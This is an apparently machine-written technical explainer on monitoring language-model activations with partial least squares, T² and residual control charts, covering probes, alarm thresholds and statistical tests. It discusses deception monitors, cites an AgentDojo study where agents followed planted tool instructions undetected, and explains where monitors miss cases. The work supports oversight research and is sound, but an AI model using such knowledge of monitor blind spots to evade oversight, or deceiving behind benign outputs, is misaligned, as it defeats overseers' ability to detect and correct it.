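# Monitoring language model activations with partial least squares and control charts

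## What does it mean to monitor activations for a labelled behaviour?

Activation monitoring means watching the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text, to detect a property such as deception or harmful intent. The property is called a *labelled behaviour* because an operator collects examples with and without it and labels each one. A small statistical model fitted to the activations from these examples then scores new activations, and a score above a set limit raises an alarm.

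One design for such a monitor uses statistical methods from the chemical industry, where engineers compress hundreds of sensor readings into a few quantities and plot these on control charts. They can compress the readings with partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that projects data onto a few directions, chosen so that the projections covary strongly with a label.

### Tokens, layers and activations

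A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has a part called attention, which moves information between the tokens' vectors, and a part that transforms each vector separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for each token the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For monitoring, an *activation* is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. With 4,096 entries per vector, a 500-token response produces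 about two million numbers at a single layer.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no general reason to expect any single number in an activation to mean anything by itself. A monitor has to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

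### From a score to an alarm

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that computes a score from activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. To score a whole prompt or response, one can average its token scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the baseline for work at Google DeepMind on probes fitted to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from one layer in the middle of the model. When a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing the response.

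Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Suppose an operator tests a probe on 1,100 responses, of which 100 show the behaviour, and counts the alarms:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases without the behaviour that raise an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The *detection rate* is the share of cases with the behaviour that raise an alarm, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. The counts also depend on the *alarm unit*, which is what the operator treats as one case (a token, a response, a conversation or a task).

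Researchers often summarise a probe with a different number, the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

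Here S⁺ is the score of a case with the behaviour and S⁻ is the score of a case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The formula has no threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. Suppose 5% of the negative cases score above every positive case and the rest score below every positive case. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 5% detects none of the positive cases.

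*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports something close to this in an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results a software agent gets back from its tools. The probe read the agent's activations just after the agent had processed such a result, and predicted whether it would carry out the planted instruction. The AUROC was 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Part of the gap arises because the budget applied to groups of ten attempts at the same task, not to individual attempts. Gao also considers the result under-supported, since the plan required at least 40 positive cases.

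The same study found less extreme results in two other settings, high-stakes inputs and refusal prediction. Monitors that combined activations with visible features reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and detected 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting. This performance is useful, but well below what a reader would expect if they mistook the AUROCs for detection rates.

### Why read activations as well as text

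One reason to monitor activations is that it costs less than having a second language model read every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that a second model about as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of running the service. The monitored model already computes its activations as it produces text (the *forward pass*), so the only extra work is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error fell further when a language model judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, although the error bars are wide.

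Timing also matters, especially for agents. When an agent requests a file deletion or a payment, a monitor can check the model's activations before any tool executes the request, so an alarm can come early enough to stop the action. A text monitor can also read the request before it runs, but it needs a separate model call.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that monitoring outputs alone is insufficient, because a model might produce benign-looking outputs while its internal reasoning is misaligned. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors. If that held exactly, two monitors that each miss 30% of cases would together miss only 9%, but would raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one alone.

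A model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain any information about the behaviour that the input lacks. Gao gives a short proof. Let O be everything the model has processed up to the moment of monitoring, and let A = f(O) be the activation, where f is the model's fixed computation. Any decision rule h that uses A can be written as h(f(O)), which is a rule that uses O, so the best rule that uses O does at least as well as the best rule that uses A. This result holds only if O is complete. If the model also processed a hidden system prompt, a reviewer who sees only the final answer lacks information that the activations may carry.

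Activations can make information about a network's input easier to use, although they cannot add to it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the example of a photograph of a lion, which would help a person in time, while a raw printout of the image file's bytes would not, even though it contains more information. They fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the error in naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Training explains much of this improvement but perhaps not all of it. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

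The proof does not refute the argument about deception, but the argument is weaker than it first appears. A probe can use the results of the model's computation, which a human reader cannot redo from the text, and it adds very little computation of its own. But a high score shows only that the activations contain a pattern associated with the label, which is not direct evidence of a concealed intention.

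### Control charts and their two phases

A control chart plots a measurement over time against fixed limits. Walter Shewhart developed the technique at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In the standard form, described in IEEE's *Control charts*, a centre line marks the process average and two outer lines lie three standard deviations above and below it. The limits allow for the fact that every process varies. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) states that operators should adjust a process only when the variation has an assignable cause, and leave ordinary fluctuation alone.

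A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate, but having every point inside them does not prove that nothing is wrong. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* gives an example in which 30 points are all within the limits, but the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last 5 below it, so something has probably shifted.

*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) describes two phases of work with control charts. In Phase I the analyst studies past data, checks that the process was stable when it produced them, and estimates its normal average and variation. In Phase II the analyst tests each new observation against the limits from Phase I. For an activation monitor, the Phase I data are a *reference set* of examples without the labelled behaviour.

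Bersimis and colleagues describe a chemical process with three quality measurements, which they monitored on one joint chart because the measurements were strongly correlated. If two measurements normally rise together, a high value of one with a low value of the other is abnormal, even when each value is normal by itself. They computed their estimates from the first 100 time points, which were in control. The 101st fell outside the chart's limit, and further analysis traced the signal to one of the three measurements. Harold Hotelling introduced this kind of joint monitoring in 1947, in work on bombsights, using a distance statistic called T² that accounts for the correlations.

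Hotelling's approach does not scale directly to activations. It requires estimating how every pair of variables varies together, which for 4,096 variables means about 8.4 million quantities. Chang and Ghafariasl cite a guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up an ordinary chart, which would be far too few. The activations are therefore first projected onto a small number of components. With five components, there are only 15 quantities to estimate. One chart can then track T² for the components, and another can track the residual, the part of the activation that the components leave out.

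The analogy with a factory is loose because factory operators try to hold a process near a target, while a language model's activations vary widely in normal use. Users may ask about cookery in one message and contract law in the next, so a departure from the reference set may only reflect an unfamiliar subject. The labels are meant to connect the chart to the behaviour the operator cares about.

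### Two traditions

*Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance* (Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin, 1991) described chemical plants whose computers collected hundreds to thousands of readings every few seconds while the staff watched only a few of them. The paper used PLS and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) reviewed the growing field.

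The method has changed little since then. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running a simulated chemical process, fits PCA to 3,040 samples from about 25 hours of normal operation. It reduces 42 features to 23 components that account for 95.6% of the variance, and sets each limit at or above the 99th percentile for normal operation. It confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed a limit.

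Linear probing of neural networks took shape later, with Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and intended them as tools for understanding it. Ten years after that paper, Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had put probes for detecting misuse into the public Gemini service.

No published study appears to have used PLS, T² charts and residual charts together on a language model. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) applies PLS to a language model's activations but does not use control charts. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) runs control charts on the internal representations of neural networks, without PLS.

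### The pipeline

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) outlines a general procedure for monitoring a deployed model, which is to define a score, estimate how it behaves under reference conditions, and apply a rule that detects lasting departures from that behaviour. Applying this procedure to activations with PLS and control charts takes seven steps.

1. Collect labels. The operator assembles examples with and without the behaviour, and keeps some of those without it as the reference set.
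2. Extract activations. The model processes every example, and the operator stores the vectors from a chosen layer, either for particular tokens or as an average over the response.
3. Project. PLS finds a few components, and each activation of several thousand numbers becomes a handful of component scores, together with a behaviour score that is higher the more the activation resembles the positive examples.
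4. Compute the statistics. For each case the operator calculates T² and the residual statistic alongside the behaviour score.
5. Set the limits. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) recommends dividing the Phase I data, with one part for fitting the model and the other for the limits, because errors in the fitted model otherwise distort them. For a false-positive rate of 1% on one chart, the limit is the 99th percentile of that chart's statistic on the second part.
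6. Raise alarms. The operator decides in advance what an alarm leads to, for example a block, a human review or a check by a stronger model.
7. Recalibrate. An update to the model changes its activations and can upset the limits even where the probe's ability to rank cases survives. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting the probe after such an update moved its AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, while the old threshold missed its target false-positive rate.

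## How does partial least squares turn activations and labels into scores?

Partial least squares starts from a matrix X of activations and a column y of labels. Suppose an operator has collected n responses and averaged the activations of each into a vector of d numbers. These vectors are the rows of X. Each entry of y is +1 if the behaviour is present in the corresponding response and −1 if it is absent.

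Often d is several thousand and n is smaller, so there are more weights than examples. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training labels, works poorly here because infinitely many sets of weights can usually reproduce every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. PLS instead restricts the fit to a few directions. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026) traces the method to work by the statistician Herman Wold in 1966 and credits its early development to chemists, who needed to calibrate instruments with many correlated readings.

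### The algorithm

For a single label, each component takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

1. Centre the data. Subtract from each column of X its mean, and subtract from y its mean.
2. Find the direction. For a direction w of length 1, the covariance between the projections Xw and the label is wᵀXᵀy/n. This is the dot product of w with a fixed vector, so it is greatest when w points the same way as that vector: w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.
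3. Compute the component scores, t = Xw, one for each example.
4. Regress the label and the activations on the scores. The number q = tᵀy / tᵀt is the change in the label per unit of score. The vector p = Xᵀt / tᵀt, called the *loading*, holds the corresponding change in each entry of the activation.
5. Subtract the fitted part. Replace X with X − tpᵀ and y with y − qt.
6. Return to step 2 for the next component.

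This procedure is called NIPALS (nonlinear iterative partial least squares). The subtraction in step 5 makes the scores of different components uncorrelated over the training examples, so the shares of label variance they explain add up. With several labels, Xᵀy becomes a matrix, and the first direction is its leading singular vector (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, 2025, *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*).

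To score a new activation, the operator subtracts the training mean and applies steps 3 and 5 with the stored directions and loadings. The behaviour score is the mean label plus q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …, with one term for each component kept. Every step is linear, so the calculation reduces to one weight vector β, and the behaviour score takes no more compute than any other linear probe.

### A worked example

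Suppose the activations have three dimensions. Across both classes together, the dimensions are uncorrelated and have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, so their covariance matrix is diag(4, 1, 0.25). Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. The covariances of the three dimensions with the label are (0.8, 0.4, 0). None of these values has sampling error.

The first direction is (0.8, 0.4, 0) scaled to length 1, or (2, 1, 0)/√5. Scores along it have variance (4 × 4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.4 and covariance 0.894 with the label, so q₁ = 0.894/3.4 = 0.263. Multiplying the direction by q₁ gives the coefficients after one component, (0.235, 0.118, 0).

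The loading is (1.052, 0.132, 0). After the subtraction in step 5, the covariance that remains with the label is

(0.8, 0.4, 0) − 0.894 × (1.052, 0.132, 0) = (−0.141, 0.282, 0).

Scaling this to length 1 gives the second direction, (−1, 2, 0)/√5, which applies to what is left of the activation after the first subtraction. The equivalent weights for the original centred activation are (−0.132, 1.052, 0). The second scores have variance 1.176 and covariance 0.316 with the label, so q₂ = 0.268. Adding 0.268 × (−0.132, 1.052, 0) to the earlier coefficients gives (0.2, 0.4, 0).

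Ordinary least squares gives the same answer. Since the dimensions are uncorrelated, its coefficients are their covariances with the label divided by their variances: 0.8/4, 0.4/1 and 0/0.25. After two components, no covariance with the label remains, so partial least squares has no third component to extract.

| Fit | Coefficients | Label variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One principal component | (0.2, 0, 0) | 16% |
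| One PLS component | (0.235, 0.118, 0) | 23.5% |
| Two PLS components (equal to least squares) | (0.2, 0.4, 0) | 32% |

If the behaviour scores within each class followed a normal distribution, the second component would raise the AUROC from about 0.78 to 0.83.

An activation that differs from the mean by (2, 1, 0) has component scores of 2.24 and 0.79, and a behaviour score of 0.588 + 0.212 = 0.8. An activation that differs from the mean by (2, 1, 3) has the same scores because neither component uses the third entry, even though that entry is six standard deviations from the mean. Only the residual statistic would reflect this difference.

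### From difference of means to least squares

With a two-class label, the first PLS direction is one that many simpler probes already use. If there are n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, with class means m₊ and m₋, then the centred data satisfy

Xᵀy = (2n₊n₋/n)(m₊ − m₋).

The direction is therefore the difference between the class means, even if the classes differ in size. In the example, the means are (0.8, 0.4, 0) and (−0.8, −0.4, 0). A one-component PLS model ranks cases in the same order as a difference-of-means probe and has the same AUROC, so PLS can improve the ranking only with two or more components.

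With the maximum number of components, PLS gives the same direction as least squares. For two classes, this is also the direction of the linear discriminant, a standard classifier that adjusts the difference in means for how activations vary within each class. The number of components therefore determines where PLS falls between the difference-in-means probe and the linear discriminant.

Inge Helland described the path between them precisely, in a result that *PLS* (2014) sets out. Write S = XᵀX/n for the covariance matrix of the activations and c = Xᵀy/n for their covariances with the label. After K components, the coefficient vector is some combination of

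c, Sc, S²c, …, Sᴷ⁻¹c.

These combinations make up the *Krylov subspace*, and PLS picks the one with the smallest squared error on the training labels. In the worked example, c is (0.8, 0.4, 0) and Sc is (3.2, 0.4, 0). The combination 1.25c − 0.25Sc equals (0.2, 0.4, 0), so two components are enough. Each further component enlarges the subspace, so the training error cannot rise. The coefficient vector never gets shorter, and in the example its length grows from 0.263 with one component to 0.447 with two.

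*The geometry of PLS shrinkages* (2025) analyses the *shrinkage factor*, which is the PLS coefficient divided by the least-squares coefficient along each principal axis of the data. In the example, the factors after one component are 0.235/0.2 = 1.18 for the first dimension and 0.118/0.4 = 0.29 for the second, so PLS slightly enlarges the coefficient for the high-variance dimension and greatly shrinks the other. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, also shrinks coefficients more in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones, but its factors never exceed 1.

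Damping is useful because least squares amplifies noise in low-variance directions, and real activations have thousands of these. Suppose the operator had only 100 examples. The third dimension has no true relation to the label, but its sample covariance with the label would typically be about 0.05 away from zero. Least squares divides that error by the dimension's variance, 0.25, and produces a spurious coefficient of about 0.2, as large as the real coefficient on the first dimension. A one-component PLS fit would give the third dimension a coefficient of about 0.015.

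Lu and colleagues explain that when the number of variables is comparable to the number of examples, the training error that PLS minimises is a poor guide to the error on new data. As components are added, the error on new data first falls and then rises towards that of least squares. Their method uses the same Krylov subspace as PLS but minimises the leave-one-out error, which is the error on each example when the fit excludes it. In their simulations, it was more accurate than PLS in every setting, by up to 63%. The theory behind it assumes a numerical response that depends linearly on the inputs, so the gain may be different for yes-or-no labels.

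### Principal components and logistic regression

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the label, so its first component in the worked example is the dimension with the greatest variance. That component explains 16% of the label variance, compared with 23.5% for the first PLS component. With two components, both methods explain the same amount because the data have only two dimensions. In a language model's activations, topic, language and length may account for most of the variance, and a behaviour could appear only in a much later component. De-Diego and colleagues make the general point that PCA gives a less useful representation when the target correlates strongly with directions of low variance.

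Label errors cannot distort PCA's components, which do not depend on the labels, and this is an advantage over PLS. PLS uses the labels both to choose the directions and to fit the coefficients. *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* (2009) points out that the fitted values are therefore not a linear function of the labels, unlike those of ridge regression or least squares. As a result, the usual formulas for standard errors do not apply to PLS, which is one reason to test it on held-out data.

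Logistic regression, a common choice for linear probes, models the log-odds of the behaviour as a weighted sum of the activation's entries and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. It suits binary labels better than squared error does because a case far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to its loss, while squared error penalises a score of 3 for a label of 1. But when activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, some direction usually separates the classes perfectly, and the weights grow without limit unless the operator adds a penalty on large weights.

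If the operator needs only a behaviour score, there is no general reason to prefer PLS over a well-regularised logistic regression. PLS is useful in this design because, unlike logistic regression with its single score, it also provides several component scores for the T² chart and a reconstruction of the activation for the residual chart.

### High-variance dimensions and standardising

PLS maximises covariance, which depends on scale:

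covariance = correlation × standard deviation of the dimension × standard deviation of the label.

In the worked example, the first two dimensions both have a correlation of 0.4 with the label. The first gets twice the weight in the first direction only because its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. A dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of just 0.02 would have a covariance of 2 with the label, more than twice that of either informative dimension. With 100 examples, chance would produce correlations of about 0.1, so such a dimension could dominate the first direction without containing any information about the behaviour.

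The usual remedy is to *standardise*, or divide each centred dimension by its standard deviation. In the example, the covariances with the label become (0.4, 0.4, 0) and the first direction becomes (1, 1, 0)/√2. After one component, the coefficients in the original units are now (0.2, 0.4, 0), which match the least-squares solution.

That result is unusually good because the example's dimensions are uncorrelated. Standardising rescales each dimension but does not remove correlations between them. Its effect also depends on the choice of axes, which matters for language models because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Suppose we rotate the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees. Both new dimensions have a variance of 2.5, so standardising no longer changes their relative weight, and PLS again needs two components. Without standardising, PLS gives the same scores however we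 rotate the axes.

Standardising also has a drawback. It raises thousands of low-variance dimensions to the same scale as the rest, which adds noise if most of them carry no information about the label. Whether it helps depends on the data, so the operator should compare results with and without it on held-out examples. The means, and the standard deviations if used, must come from the training data alone, and the monitor must apply the same values to every new activation.

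### Choosing the number of components

Operators usually choose the number of components by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit the model on part of the data, measure how well it predicts the labels of the rest, and compare the results for one component, two components and so on. A common rule is to take the smallest number of components whose result is within one standard error of the best. The chosen number is often small. *Regularization Strategies for Hyperplane Classifiers*, which classifies cancers from gene-expression data, reports that the best number is often far below the number of samples when the variables are strongly correlated.

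The number of components chosen is not a count of the distinct features underlying the behaviour. In the worked example, the best prediction depends on a single direction, (0.2, 0.4, 0), but PLS needs two components to find it. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment, using artificial labels that depended on one direction in 300-dimensional data with 4,000 rows. When the data were independent random numbers, the one-standard-error rule usually chose two components. When the data were GloVe word vectors, which have strongly correlated dimensions, it usually chose five or six. The extra components improved prediction on held-out data, even though the labels depended on only one direction.

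### Testing whether a component predicts

A PLS component always has some covariance with its training labels, even if the labels are random, because the algorithm searches for it. A test therefore has to use data left out of the fit. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki offer two such tests, both based on the same quantity.

They split the data at random into two halves, fit one component on the first half, predict the labels of the second and record the correlation r between the predictions and the true labels. They repeat this J times, for example 50, and transform each correlation to z = arctanh(r), which brings its distribution closer to normal. The *corrected t-test* then computes

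t = z̄ / (s √(1/J + n₂/n₁)),

where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the z values, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The analyst compares the result with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

The term n₂/n₁ corrects for the 50 splits all reusing the same examples. An ordinary t-test would use 1/J alone, which treats the splits as independent experiments. With equal halves and 50 splits, the correction makes t about seven times smaller. Without it, tests at a nominal 5% level gave significant results on pure noise in 39% of runs in one setting and 41% in another.

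The *permutation test* makes fewer assumptions. The analyst shuffles the labels at random B times, recomputing z̄ on the same splits each time. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles whose z̄ is at least as large as the z̄ from the real labels, divided by B + 1. The test is valid at any sample size if the examples are independent.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend the t-test only when there are at least 25 examples and the *stable rank* of the standardised data is at least 3. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the first principal component, so a value of 3 means the first component holds a third of the variance. The worked example's three standardised dimensions have a stable rank of exactly 3. If one direction dominates, PLS finds nearly the same direction on every split and only its sign changes, so the results no longer vary in the way the correction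 assumes.

They checked this rule on 25 combinations of data type and sample size, with labels unrelated to the data. It flagged every combination in which the t-test's false-positive rate was too high at the 5% or 10% level. In some of the combinations it passed, the t-test was conservative, which only reduces sensitivity. The permutation test rejected between 4.2% and 5.7% of the time at the 5% level throughout. For stricter levels such as 1%, the permutation test is the safer choice even when both conditions hold. It took 7.5 to 15 times as long as the t-test on their word data, but the two took nearly the same time at 20,000 dimensions and 200 examples.

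The analyst tests later components in the order they were extracted, subtracting the earlier ones and applying the t-test to what remains, and stops at the first component that fails. The permutation test is exact only for the first component. For later components, a variant uses a single split and does all the subtraction with directions fitted on the training half. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that, at a 5% significance level, this variant has at most a 5% chance of keeping any component that adds nothing.

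Activation data can easily violate the requirement that examples be independent. Tokens from one response are not independent, and neither are the honest and deceptive versions of the same prompt. The operator should use one row per response and keep related responses in the same half of each split. Paired prompts also need a different shuffle, such as one that swaps labels only within pairs.

### The word-valence result

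The main demonstration uses PLS to predict word valence, meaning how pleasant people rate a word, from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 13,365 English words. On held-out words, PLS predicted 60.1% of the variance in the ratings with two components, 61.9% with three and 62.5% with four. Rules that favour small models stop at two components, but the corrected t-test found strong evidence for the third (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴) and the fourth (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹), and the single-split variant kept all five components it tested.

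The two answers are compatible because, with more than 13,000 words, a test can detect a real improvement that is too small to matter. The fourth component adds 0.006 to the explained share. An operator building a monitor should probably treat passing the test as a minimum requirement and choose the number of components by the held-out gain, since each added component is another that the T² chart has to track and a model update can disturb.

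The evidence for these tests comes mostly from word vectors and two sets of infrared spectra. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki came closest to testing a transformer's activations when they added an artificial signal to word representations from XLM-R, a multilingual language model. With 40 examples, the t-test detected the signal in 96.5% of runs, compared with 80% for an older permutation test. They did not run either test on probes of deep activations. On their other data, they also tried a ridge probe and a supervised form of PCA. With these methods, the permutation test kept its false-positive rate at the 5% and 10% levels, while the t-test became too conservative.

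### Rotated axes

Analysts often rotate components to make them easier to interpret. One popular rotation, *varimax*, gives axes on which a few features have large loadings and the rest have small ones. Rotating the axes within the space of the PLS components doesn't change the behaviour score, because the regression coefficients on the new axes offset the rotation exactly. It doesn't change the joint test either. On the valence data, the p-value was the same before and after varimax.

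The test shows that the components together predict the label, but it does not give a p-value for each rotated axis. The analyst also cannot rerun the sequence of tests on the rotated axes, because the sequence is defined by the order in which PLS extracts the components.

A rotated axis can predict the label without matching the direction it appears to recover, as a simulation by Lenartowicz and Plisiecki illustrates. They built labels from two known directions, fitted two components and rotated them with varimax. The average cosine between the second rotated axis and the second true direction was only 0.04 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. A test of whether that axis predicted the label was still significant in 80% to 100% of runs. An operator who rotates the components of a deception monitor and names one axis "concealment" would need separate evidence for the name.

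### Earlier uses on language representations

Researchers applied PLS to word vectors before they applied it to language models' activations. *Feature2Vec* (2019) describes work from 2015 that applied PLS with 50 dimensions to words' GloVe vectors to predict the properties people list for the things the words name. *Feature2Vec* used this method as a baseline and added a version with 120 dimensions.

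The most detailed study of a language model is *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, by Heinzerling and Inui. They chose six numerical properties, including birth year, population and latitude, and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked Llama 2 13B about each person or place, for example "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then took the 5,120-dimensional activation at the last token of the name, from a layer about 30% of the way through the model. The label was the number the model gave as its answer, whether or not it was correct.

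For birth year, seven PLS components explained 91% of the variance in the answers. The figure was at least 79% for every property except elevation, where it was 43%. Across the language models studied, two to six components usually reached 95% of the best fit, while regression on principal components needed many more. Models fitted to shuffled labels or random vectors had no predictive power, so the good fits are unlikely to have come just from having so many dimensions.

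El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, fitted five components to activations from questions that compare two people or places, such as who was born first. The components explained more than 80% of the variance in birth year in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and about as much of the variance in death year and latitude in the Llama model. The fits used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so these are favourable cases.

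Both groups also tested whether the models use these directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues added a multiple of the first PLS direction to the activation and counted how often the model's yes-or-no answer changed. For birth and death years, the answer changed more often than with a random direction, but only when they intervened in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, where the model's answers were close to guessing, the difference was small. Heinzerling and Inui shifted activations by varying amounts and found that the birth years in the answers rose with the shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. A later component was sometimes more effective than the first. For Karl Popper, the correlation was 0.98 with the fifth component and 0.91 with the first.

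Moving activations along birth-year directions also changed the death years that Llama 2 13B gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Across all properties, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the two averages were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is natural because people born later tend to die later, but a direction that predicts one property well can also affect others. A direction fitted to deception might likewise respond to fiction, role-play or sales talk if these often accompanied deception in the training examples.

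## What do the T² and residual charts each detect?

Partial least squares splits an activation into a part that its components reconstruct and a leftover part. The T² chart plots how far the component scores lie from their normal average, and the residual chart plots the size of the leftover part. Neither chart measures the behaviour, so an operator still needs to chart the behaviour score separately.

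### The two distances

For an activation with component scores t = (t₁, …, t_K), the T² statistic is

T² = (t − μ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (t − μ),

where μ is the mean of the scores in the reference set and Λ is their K × K covariance matrix. If the scores are uncorrelated in the reference set, T² is the sum of (t_k − μ_k)²/λ_k over the components, where λ_k is the variance of score k. *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) describes it as the standardised squared distance from the centre of the component space. With two components, the points with the same T² form an ellipse, which is longest in the direction where normal scores vary most.

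The residual statistic uses the loadings p₁, …, p_K from the PLS fit. They give a reconstruction x̂ = t₁p₁ + … + t_Kp_K of the centred activation x, and the residual is e = x − x̂. Its squared length is

SPE = ‖e‖² = e₁² + … + e_d².

SPE stands for squared prediction error, where the "prediction" is the reconstructed activation, not the predicted label. Many papers call it Q.

In principal component analysis, SPE is the square of the shortest distance from the activation to the plane of the components. This isn't quite true for PLS, which projects at a slant. Pan, Dong and Qin (2015), in *Fault Diagnosis Using Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures*, credit Li, Qin and Zhou with showing that the PLS projection is oblique. The formula for SPE stays the same, but the squared lengths of the reconstruction and the residual need not add up to that of the activation. In the earlier worked example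 with one component, the activation (4, 2, 0) has a squared length of 20, but its reconstruction has a squared length of 22.5.

An early industrial application shows why engineers plot both. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, analysed 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor, each with 10 variables measured at 100 time points. They reduced each batch's 1,000 numbers to two principal components. Six batches lay far from the others in the plot of component scores, and a seventh stood out because of its residual. Three more batches had final quality well outside the acceptable range, but this first analysis did not single them out. Both charts can therefore miss faults that barely affect the measurements.

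### Why project before measuring distance

Computing T² from the whole d-dimensional activation requires inverting the activation's covariance matrix. If there are n reference examples and n is no larger than d, the matrix has no inverse, because n examples vary around their mean in at most n − 1 directions.

T² is still noisy when the reference set has only slightly more examples than dimensions. Suppose the set has 5,000 examples with 4,096 dimensions each, all drawn from a normal distribution. The sample covariance matrix can be inverted, but it greatly underestimates the variance in some directions. A new activation from the same distribution would have an average T² of about 22,700, compared with 4,096 if the operator knew the true covariance. A suitable control limit can allow for this inflation, but the extra noise makes real changes harder to detect. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2014)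 also warn in *Comparison Study of Multivariate Statistics Based Key Performance Indicator Monitoring Approaches* that very small singular values can make these inverses unstable.

*Covariance shrinkage* is an alternative to projection. It replaces the sample covariance matrix S with

S_γ = (1 − γ)S + γvI,

where v is the average variance over all dimensions, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least γv, so the inverse exists for any γ above 0. The operator can choose γ by cross-validation or with a formula that minimises the expected error of the estimate. In the worked example, where the variances are 4, 1 and 0.25, setting γ to 0.1 changes them to 3.775, 1.075 and 0.4. An activation two units from the mean along the third dimension then has a squared distance of 10 instead of 16.

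Shrinkage gives a single distance over the whole space and needs no labels for the behaviour, but that distance doesn't distinguish departures along behaviour-related directions from any others. PLS separates the two by using T² to measure departures along a few directions chosen with the labels and SPE to measure the rest. SPE doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix because it sums squared residuals without dividing by any variance.

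According to SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the procedure produces no SPE chart when the data matrix has a lower rank than the number of variables, which is always the case when there are fewer examples than activation dimensions. The operator can still compute SPE, but should set its control limit using examples left out of the fit, because new activations also vary in directions the training examples didn't cover and so tend to have larger residuals than the training examples.

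### Textbook limits for T²

If the reference scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, T² for a new case has a known distribution. Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, give the resulting limit, which for K components, n reference examples and a false-positive rate of α is

T² limit = [K(n² − 1) / (n(n − K))] × F,

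where F is the value that an F distribution with K and n − K degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. For 2 components, 200 examples and a 1% rate, the limit is about 9.5. If the operator knew the true mean and covariance, T² would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, and the limit would be 9.21.

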